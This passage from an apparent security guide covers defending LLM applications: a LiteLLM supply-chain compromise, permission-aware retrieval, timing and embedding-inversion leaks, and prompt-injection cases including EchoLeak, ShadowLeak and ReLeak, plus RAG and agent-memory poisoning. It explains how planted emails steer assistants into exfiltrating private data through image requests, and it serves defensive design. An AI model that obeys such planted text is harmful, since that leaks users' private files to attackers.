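| May 27 | LiteLLM's team put a file containing the master key in a public repository. It noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. | Revoke the key and test that it no longer works |
| October 10 | The attacker used the key to enter an experimental agent platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. | Give the platform its own token, limited to the repositories it needs |
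| After October 10 | With the owner's access, the attacker ran automated workflows that stole two engineers' tokens. | Keep secrets away from workflows that nobody has reviewed |
| October 21 | The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. | Require approval from a specific device, a rule the team had relaxed that week |

The poisoned version collected credentials whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if the application never used LiteLLM. It also tried to read the suppliers' keys from the gateway's database. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that it was available on Python's main package index for under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. That figure probably overstates the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.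 About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was already testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access.

A retailer using LiteLLM could not have revoked the key in May, but it could have pinned its software to a version it had already checked, so that new releases did not install automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says an earlier poisoned release, in March, did not affect users of its official container image because the image used pinned components. In October the attacker also replaced container images, including the one labeled "latest," so only users who had pinned a specific earlier image were safe.

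Pinning can also preserve old flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM named version 1.82.6 as safe to pin. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer) reports that versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6, a range that includes 1.82.6, contained an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys. The gateway inserted the submitted key directly into a database query, a mistake that parameterized queries prevent. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers exploited the flaw within days of its disclosure in April. A retailer that pins versions therefore also needs someone to install security fixes quickly.

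The March malware sent what it stole to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Restricting the gateway's outgoing connections to its model suppliers and its own database would have blocked that transfer. If a key leaks anyway, a spending cap limits the bill.

### Hosting the model yourself

A retailer that runs a model on its own servers no longer sends customers' messages to a supplier, and it decides how long to keep them. But it has to secure the endpoint, install updates and separate its users from one another. The thieves that Google and Mandiant investigated also looked for endpoints left open to the internet, and a private model installed in a hurry can easily be exposed this way. Thieves who got in would use up the retailer's computing capacity rather than its credit with a supplier.

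To self-host, the retailer would usually download and run an open-weight model. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues described earlier, open-weight models resisted a persistent attacker far less often than the best hosted model. This weakness matters less for an action-selector, because its protection does not depend on the model resisting attacks.

A hosted endpoint that receives very little personal data is probably the safer choice for a retailer whose chatbot mostly answers questions about sofas and deliveries. A hospital with sensitive records and an experienced security team could reasonably choose a self-hosted one instead.

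### Cached replies

A response cache saves the cost of a new model call, but it can give one user's reply to another, as in the earlier example of the salary figures. Many caches compare questions by their vectors, the same way the action-selector matches a request to its list, and return the stored reply if the match is close enough.

Tying orders to the login session does not prevent this. If one customer asks "Where is my order?" and another asks the same question five minutes later, the cache finds a match and returns the first customer's delivery details to the second. The chatbot doesn't run the order lookup, so it never checks the second customer's session.

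The retailer should cache only replies that would be the same for everyone, such as store hours. It could instead include the account in the cache's lookup key, so that a cached reply goes only to the customer who first received it. But few customers ask about the same order often enough for that to save much, and the stored answer may be out of date when they ask again.

A lookup key that includes only part of an identity is also unsafe. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Token Collision Weakens Authentication (CVE-2026-35030)* describes how LiteLLM cached users' identities using only the first 20 characters of each login token as the key. Many of these tokens begin with the same header, so in some configurations an attacker could craft a token that matched another user's cache entry and obtain that user's identity.

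Caches can spread an attack as well as private data. Lee and Voicu warn that if an attacker manipulates the reply to a common question, the cache may serve it to other people. For example, if a customer makes the chatbot announce a false refund policy, only he sees it unless the reply is cached, in which case the next customer who asks about refunds may receive the false policy and believe it. The retailer can prevent this by caching only replies generated from a listed request, without the customer's own wording.

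### Fine-tuning on private data

The retailer might also consider fine-tuning a model on past support conversations so that it answers as experienced staff do. Those conversations contain names, addresses and complaints. Fine-tuning uses the conversations to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model then uses the same weights to answer every customer.

With retrieval, each document is a separate item, and software can check a customer's permission before adding it to the context window. A fine-tuned model has no separate item for each conversation, so there is nothing for software to withhold from one customer and allow to another. Lee and Voicu conclude that only people allowed to see all the training data should be able to use the model. If *U(d)* is the set of people who may see document *d*, the people who may use the model are:

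*U*(model) = *U*(*d*₁) ∩ *U*(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ *U*(*dₙ*)

Each customer may see only her own conversations. If the training data includes conversations from two customers, no customer may see all of it, so the retailer cannot offer the model to any customer.

The rule assumes that a determined attacker can extract anything in the training data. This is cautious, because models reproduce only some of their training text, but a developer cannot tell in advance which parts. An output filter might catch a card number but would probably miss a recognizable description of someone's complaint.

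Lee and Voicu suggest removing or anonymizing personal data before training, or using differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can influence the model. For the retailer, a simpler option is to fine-tune only on invented or carefully cleaned conversations that demonstrate the right tone, and to fetch customers' details through the order service when needed. If a customer later asks the retailer to delete her data, it can delete her records from a database, but reliably removing her conversations from a fine-tuned model would require retraining it without them.

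## A company document assistant that respects each user's permissions

A manufacturer gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from the company's files, including contracts, personnel policies, engineering drawings and board minutes. In the document system, each file has an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may open it. An indexing program copies the files, cuts them into passages called chunks and puts them in one shared retrieval store. It stores each chunk with an embedding, a vector that represents the chunk's meaning. Unless the program also copies the ACLs, the store has no record of who may read each chunk.

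The search ranks chunks by how well they match the question, and the employee's rights play no part in the ranking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. If a sales representative asks about next year's layoffs, the best match is probably the confidential plan. A secure search has to return only documents that meet two conditions:

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

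Here *D* is the whole collection, *q* the question, *u* the user, *θ* the lowest acceptable relevance score and *P* the access policy.

### The last point for a permission check

Lee and Voicu divide retrieval into seven steps:

1. The user sends a question.
2. An embedding model converts the question into a vector.
3. The orchestrator searches the store for similar vectors.
4. The store returns the matching text to the orchestrator.
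5. The orchestrator combines its instructions, the question and the text into a new prompt for the model.
6. The model generates an answer.
7. The user receives the answer.

The last point for a deterministic permission check is between steps 4 and 5, before any retrieved text enters the context window. Until then, each chunk belongs to a known file with an ACL. In step 6, the model may combine five chunks into one sentence that has no ACL to check.

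Filtering the finished answer is a poor substitute for permission checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a filter that removed short runs of text matching a protected document. It stopped all copying of 20-token passages, but the model still revealed facts in other words. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

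### Three ways to enforce permissions

The company can filter chunks by permission during the search, which engineers call predicate pushdown. The indexing program labels each chunk with the groups that may read it. When an employee asks a question, the orchestrator takes her groups from the login session and adds them to the search as a condition. The database ranks only the chunks that meet the condition, so text she may not read never leaves the database.

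The orchestrator can instead filter results after the search. The database returns the best matches from the whole index, and the orchestrator discards those the employee may not read. This works with any vector database, even one without access controls for individual documents. But restricted text reaches the orchestrator, which could save it in logs if logging is misconfigured.

In a live check, the orchestrator queries the source system or a central permission service to find out whether the employee may open each file at that moment. The index therefore has to store a reference to the original file with each chunk. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for one such service, describes two versions. The orchestrator can check each candidate separately, or it can request a list of everything the employee may read and keep only the candidates on it. Both versions use current permissions,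 but they add network traffic and a new dependency. If the permission service is down, the assistant has to withhold the documents.

### Why filtering afterwards often leaves no answer

Suppose an employee may read 5% of the chunks, and permission is independent of relevance. Each of the ten best matches then has a 95% chance of being closed to her, so the probability that she may read none of them is:

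0.95^10 ≈ 0.599, or about 60%

The assistant will say it found nothing, even if a chunk she is allowed to read ranks eleventh and contains the answer. The orchestrator can fetch more candidates, but it needs 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one readable chunk, and 200 to find ten on average. Checking permissions live on search results has the same problem, and 200 permission requests per question may be slow.

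Permission and relevance are usually related. An engineer mostly asks about engineering and has permission to open most files on the subject, so she will do better than the formula predicts. The sales representative asking about layoffs will do worse, because the top matches probably all come from the same folder, which he or she can't open.

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect on a database that could not filter during the search. Their system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then removed the restricted ones. Recall@5, the share of the correct chunks that appear among the final five, was 1.000 in a collection of 100 chunks, 0.100 in one of 1,000 and 0.002 in one of 50,000. No restricted chunks got through at any size, but at 50,000 chunks the system found almost none of the correct ones. The data were synthetic, and recall might fall less steeply in a real collection.

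Filtering after ranking does work when few items are restricted. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which concerns the saved memories of agents rather than company documents, reports identical recall for filtering before and after ranking. Each test contained only eight distracting items and the later filter examined 20 candidates, so it never ran out of candidates.

Liu and colleagues cite a much worse result, in which the later filter exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts text that reached the orchestrator before the check, since a working filter would have kept that text out of the prompt.

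For most companies, it is probably best to combine a permission filter inside the search with a live check on the results. The filter finds ten chunks that the employee could read when the index was last updated, and the live check removes any she has since lost access to. Developers should test the search from an account with few permissions, because some databases gather candidates from the vector index first and filter them afterwards, even when a single query contains both the search and the filter. This can leave such an account with too few results.

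### Permission drift

The labels in the index are copies that become outdated when someone changes the original ACL. Lee and Voicu call this drift. If the legal department removes the sales team's access to a contract on Monday morning and the index next copies the ACLs on Sunday night, the assistant can quote the contract to salespeople for almost a week. Lee and Voicu advise basing the update schedule on how sensitive the data is and how often permissions change.

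Permissions in the index go out of date less often when chunks are labeled with groups instead of individual names. If the orchestrator reads each user's current groups from the identity system, an employee who leaves the finance department loses access to its chunks from her next question. Changes to a file's own ACL still have to be copied to the index.

Arceo and Narsing assume that the ownership assigned to a document during indexing never changes. This is reasonable for a service that keeps customers' documents separate, because documents rarely move between customers. The assumption does not hold for a company's shared folders, where people grant and withdraw access every day.

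In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) propose storing text, embeddings and permissions in a single PostgreSQL database, so that one transaction updates all of them. When they simulated separate systems, a document's embedding lagged behind its other data by 3.54 milliseconds on average. The single database had no lag. But neither figure includes the time a change takes to get from the document system to the database, and a delay of hours or days arises at that step.

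A live check only partly closes this gap, because it can remove a chunk that the employee is no longer allowed to read but cannot add one that an outdated filter has excluded. An employee with newly granted access therefore has to wait for the next update, which is inconvenient but does not expose any data.

Conversation history can also contain text from files the user is no longer allowed to read. If the assistant retrieved the contract on Friday, the orchestrator may send the same passage to the model again on Monday with the rest of the history, without repeating the permission check. To prevent this, the orchestrator can record which files each turn used and recheck the user's access to them before continuing. Response caches need similar care, as in the furniture retailer's case.

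### Answers that several people will read

Permissions become stricter when the assistant posts in a group chat or drafts an email. A finance director may read the salary budget, but the 12 other people in the chat may not. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that every intended recipient must have permission to read all the content behind an answer. If the recipients are *u*₁ to *uₙ*, the orchestrator may use document *d* only if:

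*P*(*u*₁, *d*) = *P*(*u*₂, *d*) = … = *P*(*uₙ*, *d*) = permit

In a large group this may leave little beyond the staff handbook. The assistant could instead answer the director privately and let her decide what to share. An email draft is harder to check because she may add a recipient after the assistant writes it. The mail program would then need to repeat the check when she sends it.

### A separate index for each tenant

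A tenant is a customer, subsidiary or other group whose data must be kept separate from everyone else's. If each tenant has its own index, a search that omits the tenant filter cannot return another tenant's documents, and other tenants' chunks cannot displace relevant ones from the results. The operator can also delete the whole index when a tenant leaves. But the orchestrator still has to choose the correct index from the login session, and choosing the wrong one exposes everything in it.

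Separate indexes require duplicate storage and updates when permissions overlap, as they do inside a company. If 40 departments each have an index, a travel policy that everyone may read has to be stored in all 40 and updated in each one whenever it changes. *HONEYBEE* (2025) describes a range of designs between a dedicated index for each role and a single shared index whose results are filtered after the search. Its method assigns roles to a limited number of partitions to stay within a storage budget. Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, so HONEYBEE uses an approximation.

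Tenants with separate indexes can still share models. Arceo and Narsing calculate that *N* tenants with their own copies of *M* models need *N* × *M* endpoints, while tenants who share the models need only *M*. With 20 tenants and three models, separate copies need 60 endpoints and shared models need three. Sharing is safe only if the checks keep other tenants' text out of the context window and nobody has fine-tuned the shared models on private data.

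The manufacturer could reasonably give each subsidiary its own index, keep another for documents open to everyone, and use permission labels within each index. Board minutes might justify a separate index, since few people read them and a leak would be serious.

### Questions answered from a relational database

Suppose a manager asks how many vacation days each person on her team has left. The answer is in a database table, but a search for similar text would find the vacation policy instead. Lee and Voicu describe a design that calls the model twice. In the first call, the model receives the question and the database schema, which lists the tables and columns, and writes an SQL query. The orchestrator checks the query and runs it. In the second call, the model receives the result and writes the answer.

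It is safer for software to hold most of the query and for the model to supply only values, as with the date range in the earlier shop example. The manager's question needs something like this:

```sql
SELECT name, vacation_days_left
FROM staff
WHERE manager_id = :session_user
  AND office = :office
```

The model may fill in the office. The orchestrator takes the manager's identity from her login and sends both values as parameters. In a system with several tenants, it would add the tenant's ID in the same way. The query returns a fixed list of columns that excludes salaries. As in the shop example, the database account is read-only. The weakness is that developers have to anticipate each kind of question and write a query for it.

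Lee and Voicu also let the model write the whole WHERE clause, which sets the query's conditions. This covers more questions but needs much stricter checking. An OR in the model's text can make the manager's condition optional if the orchestrator does not bracket that text, and a nested query can read a different table. Software would have to parse the clause and accept only listed columns and simple comparisons.

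If the model writes the entire query, the database has to enforce the limits itself, for example through a read-only account that can access only prepared views. Each view contains only the permitted columns and applies the tenant condition. Lee and Voicu suggest further checks, such as allowing one statement at a time, requiring it to begin with SELECT and raising an alert when it spans several tenants. These catch many errors, but a single SELECT statement can still return another tenant's rows if the tenant condition is missing.

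Limiting the columns does not prevent every disclosure either. A query for the average salary in each department reveals one person's pay if a department has only one member. The database can block averages for small groups, but this also leaves some legitimate questions unanswered.

### What response times and scores can reveal

PostgreSQL can apply a permission condition to every query on a table, a feature called row-level security. The results then contain no hidden rows, but Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, recovered hidden records from the time the queries took. For speed, PostgreSQL sometimes runs the user's conditions on all the rows first and applies the permission condition to the matches. The total time for query *Q* on table *T* under policy *P* is then roughly:

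time(*Q*, *T*) + time(*P*, *Q*(*T*))

The second term is close to zero when nothing matches and larger when hidden rows match the user's condition, so the delay shows whether any do. An attacker can use range conditions to halve the possibilities with each test, so about 20 tests are enough to identify one value among a million. Each test takes several measurements because network delays vary. Espiritu and Cash also combined conditions to work out which values belonged to the same row.

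Search engines can leak information about hidden documents through their relevance scores. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch rank results using statistics from the whole collection, including documents the user isn't allowed to see. Espiritu and Cash used changes in the scores to recover words, and in some cases approximate passages, from hidden documents.

These attacks depend on how freely the user can choose the query. The vacation query above allows almost no choice, but an assistant that runs any SQL the model writes may allow enough for an attack. Timing would be harder to measure because the model takes several seconds to write its answer, but displaying the query time would remove that difficulty. A document assistant should therefore hide query times and relevance scores. Separate indexes remove the shared statistics. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing attacks from their security claims,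 so their results do not show how well their system would resist them.

### What a stolen vector database reveals

Most companies store each chunk's text next to its embedding, according to Lee and Voicu, so a thief who copies the database can read the text. Weak logins and wrong permission settings make such theft easier. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, describes this as an overlooked danger.

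Even if a company stores only the embeddings and fetches the text from the document system after a live permission check, software can often reconstruct the text from a stolen embedding. Vec2Text, a widely used method, generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the stolen one and revises the text. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reconstructions scored 83 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100. Encrypting the embeddings with a method that roughly preserves distances, so that the search still works, reduced the score to 12.

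Reconstruction is also fast. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), a single round of Vec2Text took 30.7 milliseconds per record and reached 98.4% of the method's final quality. At that speed, a million records would take about eight and a half hours. But quality depends heavily on the kind of text. On clinical notes, the same study's score for matching word sequences was only 0.009 out of 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a tool poorly suited to medical language, and a thief could train a better one on similar notes.

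*Ghost Vectors* is mainly about deleted documents. Some vector databases use soft deletion, which hides an entry from results but leaves it in the index. In one test, searches averaged 672.7 comparisons both before and after a soft deletion, so the deleted entries were still part of the search structure. Their text can be recovered until the operator rebuilds the index. The paper proposes encrypting each user's vectors with a key kept in a separate system and destroying the key when the user requests deletion.

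Some researchers build permissions into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform or rotate the vectors differently for each access policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. This reduces the need for labels. But a rotation leaves the distances between a tenant's own vectors unchanged, so someone who steals the vectors can still see which of the tenant's documents resemble one another.

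The vector database and its backups therefore need the same protection as the original files. Encryption at rest helps if someone steals a disk but does nothing against a stolen login, because the database decrypts the data for anyone who signs in.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested their own open-source system with 300 synthetic documents belonging to three invented tenants. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of questions aimed at another tenant's documents returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with the filter none did. They also sent 90 prompt injections written to extract other tenants' data. Between 62% and 80% succeeded without the filter, and none succeeded with it.

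*ARBITER* (2025) instead has a language model judge whether a user's role permits an answer. The table compares these results with two others.

| Study | What it tested | Forbidden text retrieved | Accuracy or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | Search with and without a permission filter | 98–100% of probes without, 0% with | About 19 ms added to each search |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | Agent memories, with and without permission checks before ranking | 82% of contexts without, 0% with | Recall of permitted items 0.298 higher with checks |
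| Budigi and Sirigiri | Simulated faulty filter in the application, against a filter in the database | 0.2% of queries against 0% | 1.77 ms against 0.46 ms for a search limited by tenant and category |
| *ARBITER* | A language model that judges access by role | Not reported separately | 85% of decisions correct |

If software excludes a chunk before ranking, no wording of the question can bring it back, so the zeros mainly confirm that the code works as designed. This resistance to rewording is an advantage over the text filters discussed earlier. Budigi and Sirigiri's 0.2% is little evidence about real systems, because they simulated both the separate databases and the bugs in the filter.

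ARBITER's 85% would be a poor result for an access control system. Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter did better on the same test, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 0.93 to 0.94, compared with 0.89 for ARBITER. A model may still be useful for finding sensitive files that nobody has labeled.

The filter added 19 milliseconds, about 14 of them to confirm the user's identity. That delay is negligible next to the three to seven seconds that Arceo and Narsing's hosted model took to answer. Moving the orchestrator from the user's device to the company's server added about three seconds per answer. Arceo and Narsing consider the move necessary where users may be hostile, because someone who controls the device can skip the filter and call the unfiltered search directly.

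Permission filtering also made the retrieved text more relevant. In Arceo and Narsing's retrieval test, the share of relevant chunks among the top five rose from 0.200 to 0.433, because chunks the user was not allowed to see no longer took up places.

All of these tests assume correct labels. Liu and colleagues cite work in which leaks reappeared after researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. The injections in Arceo and Narsing's test came from the user's own questions, so the results do not cover planted documents the user is allowed to read.

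In an ordinary company, the most likely fault is an ACL that was too permissive from the start. A salary spreadsheet saved in a folder open to all staff may have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look. The assistant will find it the first time an employee asks what her colleagues earn, and every permission check will correctly allow access. Before launch, the company should search its widely readable folders for salaries, passwords and medical details, and correct the ACLs at the source.

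## EchoLeak: an outside email in Microsoft 365 Copilot's retrieval data

The salary spreadsheet leaked because its ACL was wrong, but in the 2025 EchoLeak case, an outsider could have taken private data even though the permissions were correct.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a RAG assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that an attacker could steal this data by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. Aim named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

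### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the account of the team that found it. The attack crossed four boundaries:

1. The attacker's email arrived in the employee's mailbox, which is part of the data Copilot searches. Outsiders cannot use Copilot, but anyone who knew her address could add text to its retrieval data.
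2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The search ranked the email as relevant, and Copilot put it in the context window beside her private files.
3. The email influenced the model's output. The model wrote a reply containing an image whose web address included private data.
4. Her browser tried to load the image as soon as the reply appeared, and the request carried the data out.

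Microsoft had controls at several of these points. A classifier scanned incoming text for injections but missed this one. Copilot removed outside links from its replies but did not recognize every kind of link. The web page had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a browser may load content. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

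The researchers also found a way to make one email match questions on many subjects, so an attacker would not have needed to guess what the employee would ask. Anything in the context window could leak, including earlier messages in the conversation.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Copilot read the email while scanning the inbox in the background. Ravia instead describes Copilot retrieving it in response to a question, which fits how RAG works. If Ravia is right, "zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to click anything but still had to use Copilot.

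### What Microsoft fixed

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on public information, dates the final fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and they mention reports of an option that keeps outside messages out of certain contexts.

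Nobody has reported a real attack. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia knew of no victims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, includes an entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none." CISA made that entry three days after the disclosure, too soon to reflect a long investigation. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which runs the service. A customer searching its own network logs would probably have seen only a request to a Microsoft address.

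The same record contains two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. Microsoft's is higher because the company judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data as well as read it.

### Why read permissions did not protect the store

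The employee was entitled to read every item involved, since the attacker had addressed the email to her and she already had access to the files. A permission filter inside the search would have allowed all of these items, and so would a live permission check on the results.

As in the group chats described earlier, there was more than one recipient. The image request effectively made the attacker a recipient alongside the employee, but Copilot checked only the employee's permissions.

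Read permissions control who can read a data store but do not limit who can write to it. Outsiders can write to many of the stores that companies connect to an assistant. For example, customers file support tickets, suppliers upload invoices, and strangers send calendar invitations. The designer therefore has to ask who can write to each store, as well as who can read it.

Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of Willison's lethal trifecta. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's article, Willison (2025) says similar thefts had already appeared in a dozen products. Defenders can interrupt the attack at any of its four steps, but doing so makes the assistant somewhat less useful.

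### Recording where each item came from

The indexing program can store an origin label with each chunk, such as "outside email," "web page" or "employee's document." This is easy for email, because the mail server can determine whether a message came from outside the company. The label doesn't prevent attacks on its own, but the other defenses depend on it.

Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in tags. This is a form of spotlighting, which adaptive attackers defeated in the tests described earlier. Having ordinary software act on the label is safer, for example by keeping outside email away from private files. FIDES, a Microsoft research design, uses such labels to control an agent's tool calls.

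Labels are easy to lose. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into a project plan, the index will list the whole plan as an employee's document. The model's answers also need labels if the system saves or reuses them, and under NCC Group's rule, each answer is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source.

Suppose 30% of the chunks in an employee's index come from outside and each answer draws on ten chunks. If origin is independent of relevance, the chance that all ten are internal is:

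0.7^10 ≈ 0.028, or about 3%

About 97% of answers would then carry the outside label. In practice, outside chunks probably cluster around certain subjects, which would lower the figure. But if the system restricts every answer that carries the label, employees will face restrictions most of the time.

### Keeping outside content apart from private content

EchoLeak's second step required the email and the private files to be in the same context window. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into levels of trust and drawing each answer from only one level. Copilot would use internal sources by default and outside ones only when the employee asked for them.

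Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, but their table of defenses marks this measure as failing to stop the theft. The text is more convincing, because the model cannot copy a private file that is not in its context window. The table is theoretical. A note under it refers to tests, but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

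Separation takes away much of what people want from an assistant. An employee asking why a supplier's order is late needs both the supplier's email and the company's own order records. Under this design she has to ask two questions and combine the answers herself.

Conversation history can undo this separation, just as it can undo a permission change, so a question about an outside email should start in a fresh context. According to Ravia, Copilot loaded details such as the user's and organization's names into conversations in advance, so even a fresh context may contain information worth protecting.

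A company can instead exclude only its most sensitive files. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) says that administrators can label files as sensitive and stop Copilot from summarizing them. Ravia believes no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak, but this one should have reduced what an attacker could take. The setting depends on staff labeling files correctly, and it makes Copilot less useful for the documents that matter most.

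### Admitting only reviewed sources

Reviewing every document before it enters the retrieval store keeps outsiders' text out. This suits the furniture retailer, whose chatbot uses a small set of documents written by staff. The reviewer should read the plain text that the indexing program extracts, because an attacker can hide instructions on a normal-looking page, for instance in white letters on a white background. Review takes staff time and delays new information from reaching the chatbot.

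Nobody can review a whole company's mail this way. Letting the assistant search only messages from approved senders takes less work. EchoLeak worked from any email address, so this would have stopped a stranger's message, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over an approved supplier's account. It would also exclude the first message from a new customer, which may be the one a salesperson most wants help with.

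### Displaying answers without automatic requests

The fourth step happened because the browser loads images automatically. The application can display replies as plain text, allow images only from its own server and make links clickable only if they lead to approved sites. In a post that does not mention EchoLeak, Microsoft says it blocked data theft through images after a researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported an earlier flaw, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

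Users lose pictures from the web and direct links to outside sources. That matters little for questions about vacation policy but more for research, where people need to check the assistant's sources. The application could show the full address as plain text for users to copy, although they could still be persuaded to open it.

Later attacks show how many routes for data to leave such a design has to cover. The table combines EchoLeak with cases from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

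| Attack | Product | How the attacker's text got in | How the data could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside email | An image request from the browser, passed on by a Teams service |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research connected to Gmail | Outside email | A web request from the research agent on the provider's servers |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | A link the user clicked | An image request from the browser, passed on by Bing |
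| ReLeak (three attacks) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside email | An image address, a link to a saved file, or code |

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used an approved Microsoft service to reach an unapproved address. A domain therefore belongs on the approved list only if none of its services will fetch other addresses for an outsider. SearchLeak also exploited a timing fault, in which the browser displayed Copilot's reply as it arrived and sent the image request before Copilot neutralized the images in the finished reply. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as it appears on screen, before the browser can act on it.

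ShadowLeak would have bypassed every browser control, because the request never passed through the user's browser. To stop it, the provider would have had to restrict outgoing connections from its own server. Such restrictions can fail. According to AIAIAI.FYI, which relies on reporting by BleepingComputer, Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs code), but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three ReLeak flaws between September and November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

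Safe rendering is a sensible first step for almost any assistant because it takes little effort. But three new email attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, more than a year after EchoLeak, are a good reason not to rely only on blocking the routes by which data can leave. Keeping outside email away from private files would protect those files whichever route an attacker found.

### Planted documents and false answers

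An attacker may want the assistant to give a wrong answer rather than leak a secret. For example, someone could upload a notice with false bank details to a supplier's portal that feeds the company's retrieval store. Like the forged invoice in an earlier example, the notice contains no instruction to the model. When an employee asks where to send a payment, the assistant repeats the false details. Safe rendering does not help because no data leaves the company.

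*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first systematic attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a question and the answer the model should give, then writes texts for the retrieval store. Each text must rank high enough for the search to return it and must lead the model to the chosen answer. The researchers treated writing these texts as an optimization problem and solved two versions, one for attackers who know more about the system and one for those who know less. With five planted texts for each question, the attack succeeded 90% of the time in a store of millions of texts. The defenses they tested were insufficient.

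The size of the store gave little protection because the model receives only what the search returns. Five texts are 0.00025% of a store of two million, but if the search returns ten passages and all five are among them, they make up half of what the model receives.

Five planted texts on the same question might look suspicious, so *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one. The researchers report that both versions of their attack manipulated answers effectively and outperformed earlier methods on several datasets. An attack that needs only one text is a more realistic threat, because an outsider may only be able to upload one document or edit one page.

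A system could compare the retrieved documents and follow the majority. It would then ignore one planted text among three genuine ones, but a company may have only one genuine document with a supplier's bank details. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead proposes detecting poisoned answers from the model's internal activations. This would be difficult with a hosted model, because hosted endpoints normally don't return activations.

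The most direct defense here is to limit the assistant to reviewed sources. For payments, the assistant should read bank details from a database that only authorized staff can change. Elsewhere, it can show where each source came from next to the answer. An employee who sees that new bank details came from an outside upload has a reason to call the supplier, though many people will not look at the source.

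### Agent memory as a store that outsiders can write to

Some assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the steps that solved an earlier problem. The orchestrator later retrieves relevant notes and adds them to the context window. This memory is another retrieval store, and the agent writes to it. If the agent reads a malicious web page and saves the attacker's text in a note, the orchestrator can retrieve that text weeks later as one of the user's preferences.

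Researchers have demonstrated this in ChatGPT and Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also describes ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak that could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. A separate flaw, CoSnitch, let a web page write to a user's permanent Copilot memory when Copilot summarized the page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the planted instructions would have survived even if the user had changed their password and cancelled every login session. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

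Success rates from the laboratory are harder to interpret. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack, MINJA, that used only ordinary questions to the agent. Under idealized conditions, more than 95% of MINJA's attempts to plant an entry in the agent's memory succeeded, and 70% of its attacks achieved their aim. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that many such attacks require direct access to the memory or to the agent, which an outsider would not have. It also discusses an attack through web pages that worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, which deleting duplicates would prevent.

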